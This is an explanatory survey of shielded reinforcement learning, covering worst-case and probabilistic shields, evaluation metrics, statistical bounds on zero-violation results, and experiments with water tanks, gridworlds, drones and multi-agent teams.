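# Empirical evaluations of shielded reinforcement learning on benchmarks and robots

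## What a shield does and what an evaluation measures

Shielding is a method for keeping a reinforcement learning agent from breaking a stated safety rule, both during and after learning. The agent is a program that learns by trial and error which behaviour earns the most reward, and some of its errors can do damage. At run time, a shield blocks or replaces any action that, according to a model of the agent's surroundings, could break the rule.

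Computer scientists first developed shields for reactive systems, which are controllers that respond continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied them to learning agents and tested them on robots in grid worlds, a simulated car, the Atari game Seaquest and the valve of a water tank. Applications to robotics and autonomous driving came later, and *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) still describes them as first steps. Much of the literature consists of proofs, which are always relative to a model. Experiments are needed to measure how often a shielded agent breaks the rule in practice, and how much shielding reduces reward and lengthens training.

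### The agent, the rule and the model

At each time step the agent observes a state, picks an action using a rule called its policy, and receives a reward and a new state. The standard mathematical model of this loop is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a function $P(s' \mid s,a)$ giving the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and a reward function. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, usually a little below 1, gives later rewards less weight.

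The agent does not know $P$ at the start, so it has to explore by trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict. An ordinary agent trained with a penalty for unsafe actions has to commit a violation to receive the penalty, and even when well trained, it is not guaranteed to avoid further violations.

A shield needs two inputs. One is the safety specification, a formal statement of what must never happen. Designers write it without reference to the agent's task, and many use linear temporal logic, which adds time operators to ordinary logic, such as $G$ for "at every step" and $X$ for "at the next step". Formally, a rule is a safety rule if every violation shows up within a finite stretch of behaviour and nothing afterwards can repair it. "The drone never hits a building" is a safety rule, but "the drone eventually arrives" is not, because a drone that has not yet arrived could still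 do so later.

The other input is the safety model, which describes how the environment may respond to the agent's actions. It can omit anything that doesn't affect safety. For a delivery drone, Könighofer and colleagues leave out the temperature and even the destination. The smaller model often makes a shield practical to compute even when computing the best policy from a full model would be infeasible.

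To build the shield, the designer's software first translates the specification into an automaton, a small machine that tracks whether the rule still holds. It then combines the automaton with the safety model into a game in which the environment always gives the worst response the model permits. The algorithm marks the states that break the rule, then marks every state from which the environment can force a move into a marked state whatever the agent does. It repeats this second step until it finds no new states. The unmarked states form the winning region, and the shield allows exactly those actions that are sure to stay inside it. It may therefore block an action many steps before any crash could happen. The marking takes time proportional to the size of the game.

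Worst-case reasoning breaks down if, say, a sensor might fail at any moment, because then no action is safe. Designers turn to probabilities instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, give each action a risk:

$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s',\,h-1)$$

Here $p_{\min}(s', h-1)$ is the probability of reaching an unsafe state within the next $h-1$ steps if the agent acts as safely as possible from $s'$ onwards, and $h$ is the lookahead. An action passes if its risk does not exceed a threshold. A code example in the paper uses a lookahead of 15 steps and a threshold of 0.05. If no action passes, the shield allows the least risky ones. The shield tests each step without counting earlier risks, so small permitted risks can add up, and the probability of reaching an unsafe state during an episode can exceed the threshold.

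### Before or after the choice

A pre-shield (also called preemptive shielding or action masking) gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent choose any action and replaces the choice if it is unsafe. Both can come from the same computation. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026) points out that the most permissive safe strategy serves directly as a pre-shield, and that a post-shield follows from it by keeping any permitted action and replacing the rest. Permissiveness, the number of actions a shield allows, is therefore a property of the strategy and its underlying model.

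A pre-shield in effect gives the agent a smaller decision process without the unsafe actions, but the learning algorithm must accept an action mask. Popular algorithms such as proximal policy optimization and deep Q-learning have versions that do. A post-shield works with any learning algorithm, and can even be added to a policy that has already been trained, because the agent needs no information about the shield.

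That convenience complicates credit assignment. If the agent proposes action A and the shield executes B instead, B should get the reward, but it is unclear what the agent should learn about A. Alshiekh and colleagues consider two answers. The agent can record a punishment for A, and so learn to avoid it without experiencing its consequences, or it can credit A with B's reward, which gives it no reason to stop proposing A. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the highest-ranked safe one.

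In continuous systems, where an action may be a motor thrust rather than a choice from a list, a shield can replace an action in more than one way. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes replacement, which substitutes some safe action such as a back-up controller's command, from projection, which looks for the safe action closest to the one the agent chose. Control engineers call such monitors run-time assurance. They are post-shields, though they usually rely on equations of motion rather than a finite game as their model.

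### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues work through an example small enough to check by hand. A tank holds 100 litres of hot water. Keeping the water warm costs energy, and the cost depends on the water level in a way that the agent has to discover. The agent controls only the inflow valve. With the valve open, between 1 and 2 litres a second flow in; with it closed, none. Between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out regardless. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. As a specification:

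$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level}>0)\;\wedge\; G(\text{level}<100)\\
\wedge\;& G\big((\text{open}\wedge X\,\text{close})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{close}\wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\
\wedge\;& G\big((\text{close}\wedge X\,\text{open})\rightarrow (XX\,\text{open}\wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Under the second line, if the valve is open now and closed one second later, it stays closed for two more seconds. The third line is the same rule with "open" and "closed" swapped.

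Suppose the agent tries to open the valve at level $L$, which would commit it to three seconds of inflow. In the worst case, 2 litres a second flow in and nothing flows out, so the level rises by 6 litres. The level must stay below 100, so in whole litres the shield allows the valve to open only if $L \le 93$. From 94, the level could reach 100. With moderate flows (1.5 litres a second in, 0.5 out), it would only rise from 94 to 97, but the shield still blocks the action because the model allows the worst case.

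The lower limit comes from the same arithmetic. Closing the valve commits the agent to three seconds without inflow, during which up to 3 litres can drain. The level has to stay above 0, so closing is safe only when the tank holds at least 4 litres. If the valve is open below that level, the shield keeps it open until the tank reaches 4 litres.

A valve that has already been in its current position for three seconds is less constrained. If it is closed, it can stay closed at levels 3 and 2 but has to open at 1, because another second might empty the tank. Once it is open, the level can no longer fall, since the smallest inflow equals the largest outflow. Near the top of the tank, a valve that is already open may stay open at 95, although the shield would not let the agent open a closed valve at that level. Which actions are safe therefore depends on the valve's recent history as well as the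 water level. The shield has to track that history, and the framework assumes that the agent can observe it too.

The game for this small water-tank problem has 602 states, made up of 100 water levels times six valve histories (open or closed, for one second, two, or at least three), plus two catch-all states. One catch-all stands for failure. The other, the "paradise" state, stands for observations that the safety model had ruled out. The shield's side wins there by definition, because the shield's guarantee lapses once the model is wrong. Building the tank's shield took less than a second on a desktop computer, and the agents that trained with it learned the optimal policy sooner.

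### What experimenters count

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Violation rate per step | Share of time steps at which the agent breaks the safety specification |
| Violation rate per episode | Share of episodes (complete runs of the task) with at least one violation |
| Intervention rate | Share of steps at which the shield changes what the agent would have done |
| Reward cost | Reward or task success that a shielded agent loses against an unshielded one with the same training conditions |
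| Sample efficiency | Number of environment steps an agent needs to reach a given performance |
| Offline computation time | Time to build the shield before training starts |
| Per-step computation time | Time the shield adds to each decision |

The per-step and per-episode violation rates can be very different for the same agent. If an agent breaks the rule on one step in a thousand, its episodes last a thousand steps, and the violations are independent, about 63% of its episodes contain at least one violation. The per-step rate also depends on whether the simulation stops at a crash, because a single accident can produce hundreds of unsafe steps if it continues.

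Reward is a poor substitute for either rate because it depends on the size of the penalty the experimenter chose. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses penalties that vary between environments, so it counts unsafe episodes separately. In a test by Pranger and Könighofer on a slippery path beside lava, an unshielded agent settled at a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training.

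Intervention rates need more care than they usually get, because their definition varies with the type of shield. For a post-shield, every overwritten action is an intervention. A pre-shield overwrites nothing, and *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) counts it as interfering whenever it removes an action that the agent might otherwise have chosen. Krasowski and colleagues use the share of altered steps for replacement and projection, but for masking they compare the average size of the safe action set during an episode with its size at the system's resting point. That ratio measures how much freedom of action the agent has, so comparing it directly with a share of altered steps can lead to a wrong conclusion about which shield intervenes more.

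When a shield overrides the agent often, a good safety record is mostly due to the override. In one pendulum experiment in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the agent could no longer vary the interval between its control updates. The override fired on 80.6% of steps, and the system degenerated into a conventional controller.

A shield's measured effect on reward and sample efficiency depends heavily on the agent it is compared with. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, tried to replicate earlier work on safe reinforcement learning from its original code and found that its comparisons favored the safe agents in several ways. Some experiments gave only the safe agents an easier range of starting positions. Others required unshielded agents to learn how to continue after crashes that no real vehicle would recover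 from, or tuned the safe method's settings but left its rival's at their defaults. When the researchers removed these differences, almost all the claimed improvements disappeared. This is a strong reason to distrust any reward comparison that does not specify the baseline. Results from a single training run are also unreliable because they vary with the random seed. The ablation study cites five seeds as a minimum and uses ten.

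There is no general reason to expect a shield to lower the agent's reward. A shield can speed up learning by keeping the agent out of useless parts of the state space, or slow it down, because the agent may learn something general from visiting unsafe states.

Computation time has two parts because designers can run safety calculations before training or while the controller is operating. With finitely many states and actions, they can calculate the risk of every action once, before training, and store the results, so that the shield only has to look up an entry at each step. This is rarely possible in continuous state spaces, where the safety check has to run live, within the time the controller has for a decision. The amount of computation then depends on the type of shield. Using a fixed back-up action takes the same amount however many actions exist, while masking a discrete set of actions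 requires checking each one.

### Training and deployment need separate figures

Violations during training matter in themselves if the training happens in the real world. Ray, Achiam and Amodei argued in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) that training would shift toward the real world, and gave the example of robots that must not injure people while exploring. An agent that ends up safe after a thousand collisions has failed by this standard. If all the training happens in a simulator, the same collisions may do no harm, and only the safety of the finished policy matters.

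A single pooled figure would also hide what the agent has learned. During training, the agent explores on purpose and its policy keeps changing, so the violation rate averages over many policies. A clean training record under a shield may also be poor evidence that the underlying policy is safe. If the agent collects B's reward every time it proposes the unsafe action A, then proposing A can be part of its optimal policy, and removing the shield lets A through. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that unsafe actions may remain in the final policy even when the agent is punished for corrected actions, so they keep the shield on after training. An agent that behaves safely with its shield and unsafely without it is called shield-dependent.

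Hamilton and colleagues test directly whether a policy depends on the shield. They run each final policy on the task 100 times, in environments with and without the override active. A gap between the two violation rates reveals the dependence, which training curves recorded under the shield cannot show.

Some shields are added only at deployment. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a post-shield to a robot that has already learned its task, because the policy may have trained without hard safety limits or in a simulator that differs from the real world. Violations during training therefore don't measure the shield's effect. Any loss of reward from the shield also occurs at deployment, where the shield may force the robot to take safe but inferior actions that it never practised.

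### What zero violations prove

Many experiments with shields report no violations at all. How much this proves depends on the number of trials. Let $p$ be the true probability that an episode contains a violation. If the episodes are independent, the chance of seeing none in $N$ episodes is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

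Doctors use the same rule for complications that have not happened yet. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons for samples of more than 30. At 95% confidence, 100 episodes without a violation rule out only violation rates above about 3% (2.95% exactly). A two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5% in each tail, has a higher upper limit of about 3.7/$N$.

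A bound of three per cent is high for a robot that works near people. Lowering it to one episode in 10,000 takes about 30,000 episodes without an incident, or 500 hours of operation at one minute per episode. Running that many episodes is easy in a gridworld but close to prohibitive on hardware.

The steps of an episode depend on each other, so 100 episodes of 1,000 steps do not count as 100,000 independent trials in $N$. A hundred runs of one trained agent without a safety violation support a claim about that agent and the starting conditions it faced. For a claim about the training method, $N$ is the number of separately trained agents. If ten agents are trained with different seeds and none is unsafe, the exact upper bound on the share of unsafe agents is 26%.

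If the environment is itself a finite model, a program called a model checker can compute a given policy's violation probability directly, without test episodes. This works for Pranger and Könighofer's gridworlds because their software generates the safety model from the environment's definition. For a worst-case shield like the water tank's, the proof covers every sequence of events that the safety model allows, including ones that tests would never reach. A violation in such an experiment means that the code has a bug or the model is wrong, and a run without violations is a check on the code.

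The $3/N$ bound is most useful for risks the proof does not cover. A learned safety model may be inaccurate, a physical robot may slip in ways its equations omit, and a vision system may misread the object the shield is supposed to avoid. In these cases the proof still holds for the model but does not establish the violation rate in the real environment, so the experimenter has to estimate that rate by counting violations.

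## What the safety theorems guarantee, and under which assumptions

### The absolute guarantee

The main theorem about worst-case shields, proved by Alshiekh and colleagues, is that every run the environment, agent and shield can produce together satisfies the safety specification, as long as the real environment stays within the safety model. They also prove that the shield always has an action to offer. Both results hold because the winning region is constructed so that every state in it has at least one action that is sure to keep the system inside the region. The proof does not depend on what the agent has learned, so the guarantee holds from the first step of training.

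The theorem assumes that the real environment stays within the safety model, meaning that it never triggers the model's error state. The model is an automaton that reads the sequence of actions and observations, and it enters the error state as soon as it reads something the designer ruled out. The model may allow far worse behavior than the real environment produces. In a demonstration with two delivery drones, Könighofer and colleagues model the second drone as an opponent that tries to hit the first, so their guarantee holds however the second drone flies.

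When the environment departs from the model, the game moves to a "paradise" state, where the shield's side wins by definition. Without this state, the game would let the environment empty a full water tank in one second, and no state would be safe. The proof therefore shows only that no violation can occur before the environment first departs from the model. After that, a shield built exactly this way stops intervening, because every action in the paradise state counts as winning. Könighofer and colleagues tell designers to define a fallback, such as braking or landing, for states outside the winning region, but the theorem does not cover what happens under the fallback.

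### Minimal interference

A shield that allowed only one safe action in every state would also satisfy this theorem, but it would leave the agent nothing to learn. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore also prove minimal interference. Whenever their shield blocks an action, that action would create a non-zero probability of a violation in some environment consistent with the safety model and with everything observed so far, however the agent behaved afterwards. They construct this environment by making every response that the model permits equally likely. This means that no shield with the same model could allow the action and keep its guarantee.

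However, the environment in the proof may differ from the real one. The water tank's shield counts as minimally interfering even if the real flows are always moderate and many of its blocks are unnecessary. The non-zero probability can also be tiny. With a coarse model, a shield can meet the definition and still block most of the actions that would have earned reward.

### When some risk is allowed

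A probabilistic shield allows an action if the minimal probability of reaching an unsafe state within the lookahead is at most the risk threshold. The lookahead has to be finite for this rule to be useful, because an event with a small but constant probability at each step is certain to happen eventually. Könighofer and colleagues suggest basing the lookahead on the length of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes.

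The review illustrates the weakness of this rule with a chain of five states, $S_0$ to $S_4$. In each of the first four, action A moves the agent safely to the next state. Action B does the same with probability 0.9, but leads to a bad state with probability 0.1. The specification limits the probability of reaching a bad state within four steps to 0.1, so an agent can take B once without violating the specification.

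At $S_0$ the shield assumes that the agent will take A from then on, and computes the risk of B as $0.1\times 1+0.9\times 0=0.1$. That equals the threshold, so B passes. If the agent survives, the shield does the same sum at $S_1$ and gets the same answer, and so on down the chain. An agent that takes B every time reaches a bad state with probability

$$1-0.9^4=0.3439,$$

or about 34%, more than three times the limit. The shield has made no mistake by its own rule. At every step there was a way to continue with little further risk, but nothing obliged the agent to take it.

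A stricter threshold does not fix this. Four equal risks combine to at most 0.1 only if each is below about 0.026, and at that threshold the shield blocks B altogether, even though taking it once would be acceptable. Könighofer and colleagues also consider a shield that remembers whether the agent has already taken B. They object that such shields tend to be conservative and hard to compute, and that they restrict the agent because of dangers it has already escaped. The last objection is somewhat persuasive for a single flight, since a drone that got lucky at $S_0$ is no worse off at $S_1$. It is much less persuasive for an operator who has promised at most 100 crashes in 1,000 flights and is on course for 344.

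### Shields that count earlier risks

In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) design shields that keep the total risk within a limit. They first prove that no perfect solution exists. Suppose an agent enters one of two rooms, each with probability 0.5. Both rooms offer a harmless action and a fatal one, and the limit on total risk is 0.5. An agent that would take the fatal action in only one of the rooms stays within the limit, whichever room it is, but an agent that would take it in both is certain to die.

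The shield observes only the room the agent has entered. Blocking the fatal action in the left room interferes with one acceptable agent, but if the shield allows it there, it must block the action in the right room, which interferes with another. For every overall limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment like this in which no shield can both keep all agents within the limit and avoid interfering with acceptable agents. At a limit of 0, the worst-case shield does both.

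One way to weaken the requirements is to keep a running total of the risk the agent has taken. Let $V_{\min}(s)$ be the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching a bad state from $s$, and $Q_{\min}(s,d)$ the same probability once the agent has made choice $d$. The incurred risk after a history of choices is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big(Q_{\min}(s_k,d_k)-V_{\min}(s_k)\big),$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability that the run reaches step $k$ along the path it took. In the chain, the first B adds 0.1 and the second would add $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. The total would be 0.19, so the shield blocks the second B.

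Heck and colleagues call this the optimistic shield, because it assumes that the agent would have acted as safely as possible on the paths it did not take. It never interferes with an acceptable agent, but in the two-room example it allows both fatal actions, and the total risk is 1. Their pessimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted as unsafely as possible on those paths. It always keeps the risk within the limit, but in the experiments it allowed the same actions as a worst-case shield.

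"Saturated" shields lie between these two. They respect the limit, but would break it if they allowed any further behaviour. In the example, one saturated shield allows the fatal action only on the left, and another allows it only on the right. Heck and colleagues prove that saturated shields always exist and give a step-by-step method for approaching them. The method starts with a shield that allows only the least risky actions, then goes through a record of the agent's past choices. It adds each choice, together with the history that led to it, if every agent the enlarged shield permits would stay within the limit. The order of the choices matters because a useless risk early in the record can use up the allowance for a valuable one later.

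The record can come from a log collected in advance (the offline shield) or grow after every episode (the online shield). Updating it within an episode would be unsafe, because an episode that led to either the left or the right room would immediately add that room's fatal action to the record, and the agent would die.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, 2025) had already closed the gap differently, by requiring more information from the agent. Each state carries a remaining risk allowance, and with every action the agent declares how it will divide the allowance among the possible next states. The shield accepts the declaration if the probability-weighted average of the new allowances does not exceed the old one and no state receives less than its unavoidable risk. In the two-room example, an agent could assign an allowance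 of 1 to the left room and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5. The shield then has the agent's planned allowance even for the room it does not enter, which resolves the dilemma. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy learned this way respects the limit during and after training, if the safety model has the right probabilities. However, the agent has to learn to manage the allowance, so this shield cannot simply be added to a finished policy as a post-shield can.

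### Tests with greedy, timid and random agents

Heck and colleagues tested their shields in four simulated environments: a slippery corridor with a pit (15 states), a device that serves requests until its battery runs out (797 states) and two drone-delivery grids (1,859 and about 87,000 states). They used three agents in each environment. The greedy agent had trained for reward alone, the timid agent had trained with rewards that favoured safe choices, and the random agent chose among the available actions with equal probability. Each agent was tested under three overall limits per environment, for a total of 36 combinations.

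The baselines were the worst-case shield and the δ-shield, an older, memoryless probabilistic design that compares an action's risk with the lowest risk available in the same state. The original δ-shield allows risk up to a certain multiple of that minimum. The minimum was zero in all four environments, so the shield allowed no risk, and Heck and colleagues also ran an additive version. They measured permissiveness as the share of the agent's choices that passed unchanged during the first 50 steps, which is one minus the intervention rate. A model checker computed the risk for most shields. The online shield keeps changing, so they estimated its risk from three simulations of a million steps each.

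The table gives results at an overall limit of 0.05. Each cell for a shield shows the probability of reaching a bad state, then the share of choices allowed.

| Environment and agent | No shield | Worst-case | Additive δ | Online | Offline | Offline, memoryless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large drone grid, greedy | 0.912 | 0.000; 16% | 0.000; 16% | 0.050; 25% | 0.050; 26% | 0.000; 16% |
| Battery device, greedy | 0.479 | 0.000; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.047; 84% | 0.050; 85% | 0.044; 84% |
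| Small drone grid, timid | 0.014 | 0.000; 55% | 0.002; 73% | 0.008; 81% | 0.011; 86% | 0.000; 55% |
| Small drone grid, random | 0.962 | 0.000; 72% | 0.052; 84% | 0.000; 72% | 0.000; 72% | 0.006; 75% |

The additive δ-shield exceeded the limit in 12 of the 36 combinations. It allowed every action by the greedy agent on the battery device, even at a limit of 0.01. The offline and online shields never exceeded the limit, and they usually allowed the greedy agents more actions than the worst-case shield did. The online shield was only slightly more restrictive than the offline one, so designers do not need a log in advance.

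The gains were uneven. A million recorded steps did not improve the offline shield for the random agent on the small drone grid, presumably because a random agent seldom repeats a history. A memoryless version, which considers only the current state, did slightly better there but much worse for the greedy agents on both drone grids. The timid agent on the small grid had a risk of only 0.014 without a shield, but even at a limit of 0.2, the offline shield overrode about 14% of its choices because the shield must also keep riskier agents within the limit.

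Computation was fast at this scale. Calculating the minimal risks took less than a second per environment. The worst-case shield processed between 2,200 and 2,900 queries a second, including simulation time, and the online shield between 700 and 1,800. The online shield slows down as episodes get longer, but it still took less than 4 milliseconds per query with 200-step episodes. Memory overhead stayed below 500 MB. In most cases the offline shield came close to its final permissiveness after 40,000 steps of data.

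These experiments support the proofs and show that the shields are practical for small models. But the share of actions a shield allows predicts reward poorly, since a single blocked action may be the one that completes the delivery.

### Convergence of learning

A separate theorem concerns whether a shielded agent still learns. Alshiekh and colleagues point out that the shield and the environment together form one Markov decision process, whose states combine an environment state with a shield state, so any algorithm that converges on ordinary Markov decision processes also converges on this one. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the shield's state (for the water tank, how long the valve has held its setting), unless the current observation already determines it. It also assumes that a post-shield picks its substitute actions from a probability distribution that stays constant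 over time.

The agent converges to the best policy that the shield permits, which may be worse than the best safe policy in the real environment if the safety model overestimates the risk. This guarantee assumes a fixed shield, which excludes some useful designs. Könighofer and colleagues suggest relaxing the risk threshold as the agent becomes more proficient, and the online shield of Heck and colleagues changes after every episode. According to a lemma in *RECREG* (2026), Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state, still converges under a changing shield if the shield's errors vanish over time and the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often.

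None of these results bounds how fast the agent learns. They assume infinitely many tries, which no finite training run provides, and a shield could make learning ten times faster or ten times slower without contradicting them. They also preserve a guarantee only if the learning algorithm already had one, and algorithms based on neural networks often don't. Claims that shields improve sample efficiency therefore depend entirely on experiments.

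### What the theorems assume

The later tests put five assumptions under strain.

- The safety model covers everything the environment can do. If the inflow to the water tank reached 2.5 litres a second instead of 2, the shield would still let the valve open at 93 litres, and three seconds later the level could be 100.5. A probabilistic shield needs correct probabilities as well. When designers estimate these from data, the bound holds only with a stated confidence, as Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) show in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, or up to a slack that depends on the estimation error, as in *ProSh* (2025).
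- The shield observes the state correctly. Könighofer and colleagues note that a shield can keep the system out of any state labelled "collision" but cannot ensure that a vision system classifies an object correctly. Delayed observations cause the same problem, because the shield then judges a state that has already passed.
- Actions take effect on time. In the theorems, the environment executes each action before the next observation. The tank's shield lets an open valve stay open at 97 litres, because it can still close the valve at 99. If the valve took a second to respond, the level could reach 101.
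- A safe action exists. The agent has to start inside the winning region, or, for a probabilistic shield, in a state from which some policy meets the limit. If the tank holds 97 litres and the valve opened one second ago, closing it breaks the three-second rule and leaving it open risks an overflow. A shield with a short lookahead may let the agent walk into such a dead end, because it detects the danger only when every remaining action is unsafe.
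- The shield stays on after training. The theorems describe the agent and the shield together, so they do not rule out shield dependence.

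## Controlled experiments in gridworlds with a known safety model

A gridworld is a simulated board on which an agent moves from cell to cell. The experimenter writes its rules, so the safety model can match the environment exactly, the shield can observe the true state, and every action takes effect immediately. The theorems already prove that an agent with a worst-case shield commits no violations under these conditions, so the open questions are how quickly shielded agents learn and how much reward they give up.

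### The first tests

In 2017, Alshiekh and colleagues trained a robot on two grids. It could move north, south, east or west, and earned a reward for visiting coloured regions in a fixed order. The first grid had 9 by 9 cells, with walls and four bombs. The robot was not allowed to hit a wall or stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The second grid had 15 by 9 cells and an opponent that circled the centre, and the robot had to avoid the walls and the opponent. The robot received a penalty for each violation.

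Building the shield took 2 seconds for the 9x9 board and 0.6 seconds for the 15x9 board. The smaller board probably took longer because its shield also has to track how long the robot has been on a bomb.

The robot used tabular Q-learning, which keeps its action values $Q(s,a)$ in a table and adjusts them after each step:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big]$$

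Here $\alpha$ is the learning rate, and the maximum is the value of the best action in the next state. On both boards, only unshielded robots had episodes with negative total reward, and the shielded robots tended to learn faster. A large penalty for unsafe actions was not an adequate substitute for a shield. On the 9x9 board, an unshielded robot with this penalty did not reach the maximum reward, while the ordinary unshielded robot and the shielded robot both did.

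On the 15x9 board, Alshiekh and colleagues compared post-shields that receive one proposed action with post-shields that receive a ranked list of three, with and without a penalty for corrected actions. Only the robot that ranked three actions and received no penalty found the optimal path. They do not explain why, but the reason may be how the shield chooses substitutes. If the robot proposes a single unsafe move, the shield replaces it with a safe move that was fixed arbitrarily when the shield was built, which may lead away from the target. If the robot ranks three of its four moves, the shield chooses for itself only when all three are unsafe, so the robot's own estimates almost always determine the detour.

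The penalty may have done harm because the opponent moves. A step toward the target is unsafe only while the opponent is close, and a penalty then lowers the value of a step that is usually good, unless the robot's table distinguishes between the opponent being close and being far away. The result on the 9x9 board fits this explanation, since the walls and bombs there do not move and a robot with three ranked actions reached the maximum reward despite the penalties.

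Ranking also lets the robot learn more from each step. After a correction, a robot that proposed one action can update two values, one for the rejected action and one for the executed action. A robot that ranked three actions can update up to four.

For the water tank, Alshiekh and colleagues chose an energy cost with several local minima, so an agent can settle on a level that uses less energy than neighbouring levels but not the least overall. They trained agents with Q-learning and with SARSA, which replaces the maximum in the formula above with the value of the action the agent takes next. SARSA's value estimates therefore include the effects of exploratory mistakes. With both algorithms, the shielded and unshielded agents reached an optimal policy, so the shield did not reduce the final reward, and the shielded agents learned much faster. The paper does not state how many runs its learning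 curves are based on, so it is hard to judge how much the speed-up varies between seeds.

### Delivery drones

The 2025 review by Könighofer and colleagues includes two demonstrations in which a neural network learns to control a drone that has to deliver a package on a grid with buildings. They trained the network using a version of proximal policy optimization that accepts action masks, with default settings and a pre-shield.

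The first grid contains the hostile second drone described earlier. The learning drone receives a reward at the target, a penalty for a violation and a small deduction at every step. In results averaged over five runs of about 120,000 steps, the shielded drone never broke the rule and converged in a fraction of the time the unshielded drone needed. The unshielded drone eventually learned to avoid collisions, and its expected reward was similar, so planning for the worst possible opponent barely reduced the shielded drone's expected reward on this grid. Evading the other drone is the hardest part of the task. The shield handles this, so the agent only has to learn the way to the target.

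In the second demonstration, the danger is wind, which has its own direction in each cell and pushes the drone that way with a probability of 5%. The shields used a lookahead of 20 steps and a risk threshold of 0, 0.03 or 0.05. Lower thresholds led to fewer violations during roughly 400,000 training steps, but the drones with thresholds of 0.03 and 0.05 learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded drone and the drone with a threshold of 0.

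The learned routes help explain this. The unshielded drone took the shortest and narrowest path, with a relatively high risk of hitting a building. The drones that were allowed a small risk also flew between the buildings, but kept slightly further from the walls. The drone that was allowed no risk flew around the buildings.

If a single gust would push the drone into a wall, the move has a risk of at least 0.05. A shield with a threshold of 0.03 blocks it, and one with a threshold of 0.05 allows it only if the drone can avoid all further risk within the lookahead. If a crash takes two gusts in a row, its probability is about $0.05^2=0.0025$, and both shields allow the move unless many such risks add up. The drone can therefore use the passage if it stays far enough from the walls that one gust can't cause a crash.

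A threshold of 0 blocks every move after which the drone could no longer guarantee its safety for the rest of the 20 steps. This closes the passage, because a move that would lead to a crash only after two unlucky gusts is blocked just like one that makes a crash certain. The detour takes more steps, and each step reduces the reward, so the final reward is lower even if the drone flies perfectly. The detour probably slows learning too, because a drone that starts with random moves takes longer to reach a distant target for the first time.

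The unshielded drone can try every route, but it has to discover the danger by trial and error. A move that ends in a crash only when the wind blows is harmless 19 times out of 20, so the learner needs many attempts, and some crashes, before its estimate of that move settles. Because the shield has the exact probability from the start, a small allowance removes the worst routes without removing the good ones. Könighofer and colleagues state the number of runs only for the first demonstration, so small differences between the curves in the second are weak evidence.

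### MiniGridSafe

Pranger and Könighofer found the same pattern in 2026 with MiniGridSafe, their extension of MiniGrid, a popular collection of gridworlds. The extension adds slippery tiles, actions that sometimes repeat by accident, and other moving characters. Pranger and Könighofer tested pre-shields on two tasks and averaged the results of five training runs for each setting.

On the slippery path beside lava, the agent slips north or south with a probability of 0.1, depending on the tilt of the tile. It receives a reward of 1 at the goal and −1 in the lava. The shields had thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 and an unlimited lookahead, which works here because an agent can keep its long-run risk low by staying away from the lava. The shields enforced a minimum distance from it. With either threshold, the agent reached a high reward early and had few violations, which is consistent with the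 guarantee because both thresholds allow some risk. The unshielded agent kept falling into the lava throughout training.

In the other task, an adversary patrols the board. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, -1 if the adversary catches it, and -0.01 per step. With a threshold of 0, the shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and consistently avoided capture. The unshielded agent never learned to evade the adversary effectively. Its reward stayed low, and the number of captures rose steadily throughout training.

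The adversary in this task follows a fixed route, but the safety model allows it any legal move. The shield is therefore stricter than necessary, yet the shielded agent still did far better. This result and the one with the two drones suggest that worst-case shields do little harm to performance on boards with enough room to keep away from an opponent. In a narrow corridor, such a shield might block the only way through.

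### Teams of agents

When several agents share a gridworld, the safety of one agent's action depends on what the others do at the same time. A central shield can check all their actions together, but the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Four agents with five actions each have $5^4=625$ joint actions in every state. Designers can instead give each agent or region its own shield, but each shield then has less information.

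*Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Xiao, Lyu and Dolan, 2023) measured how many extra steps shielding adds on gridworld maps with four agents and known dynamics. One method, factored shielding, divides the board into regions with a shield for each. The shields don't communicate, so an agent at a border often has to wait because its shield has no information about whether the next cell will be free. The paper proposed dynamic shielding, in which shields merge when agents come close together and split when they move apart. Over five runs, neither method allowed any collisions during training, but agents with factored shields needed more steps to reach their targets. Agents with dynamic shields eventually needed about as few steps as unshielded ones. Since both methods enforced the same safety rule, the extra steps came from dividing up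 the shield.

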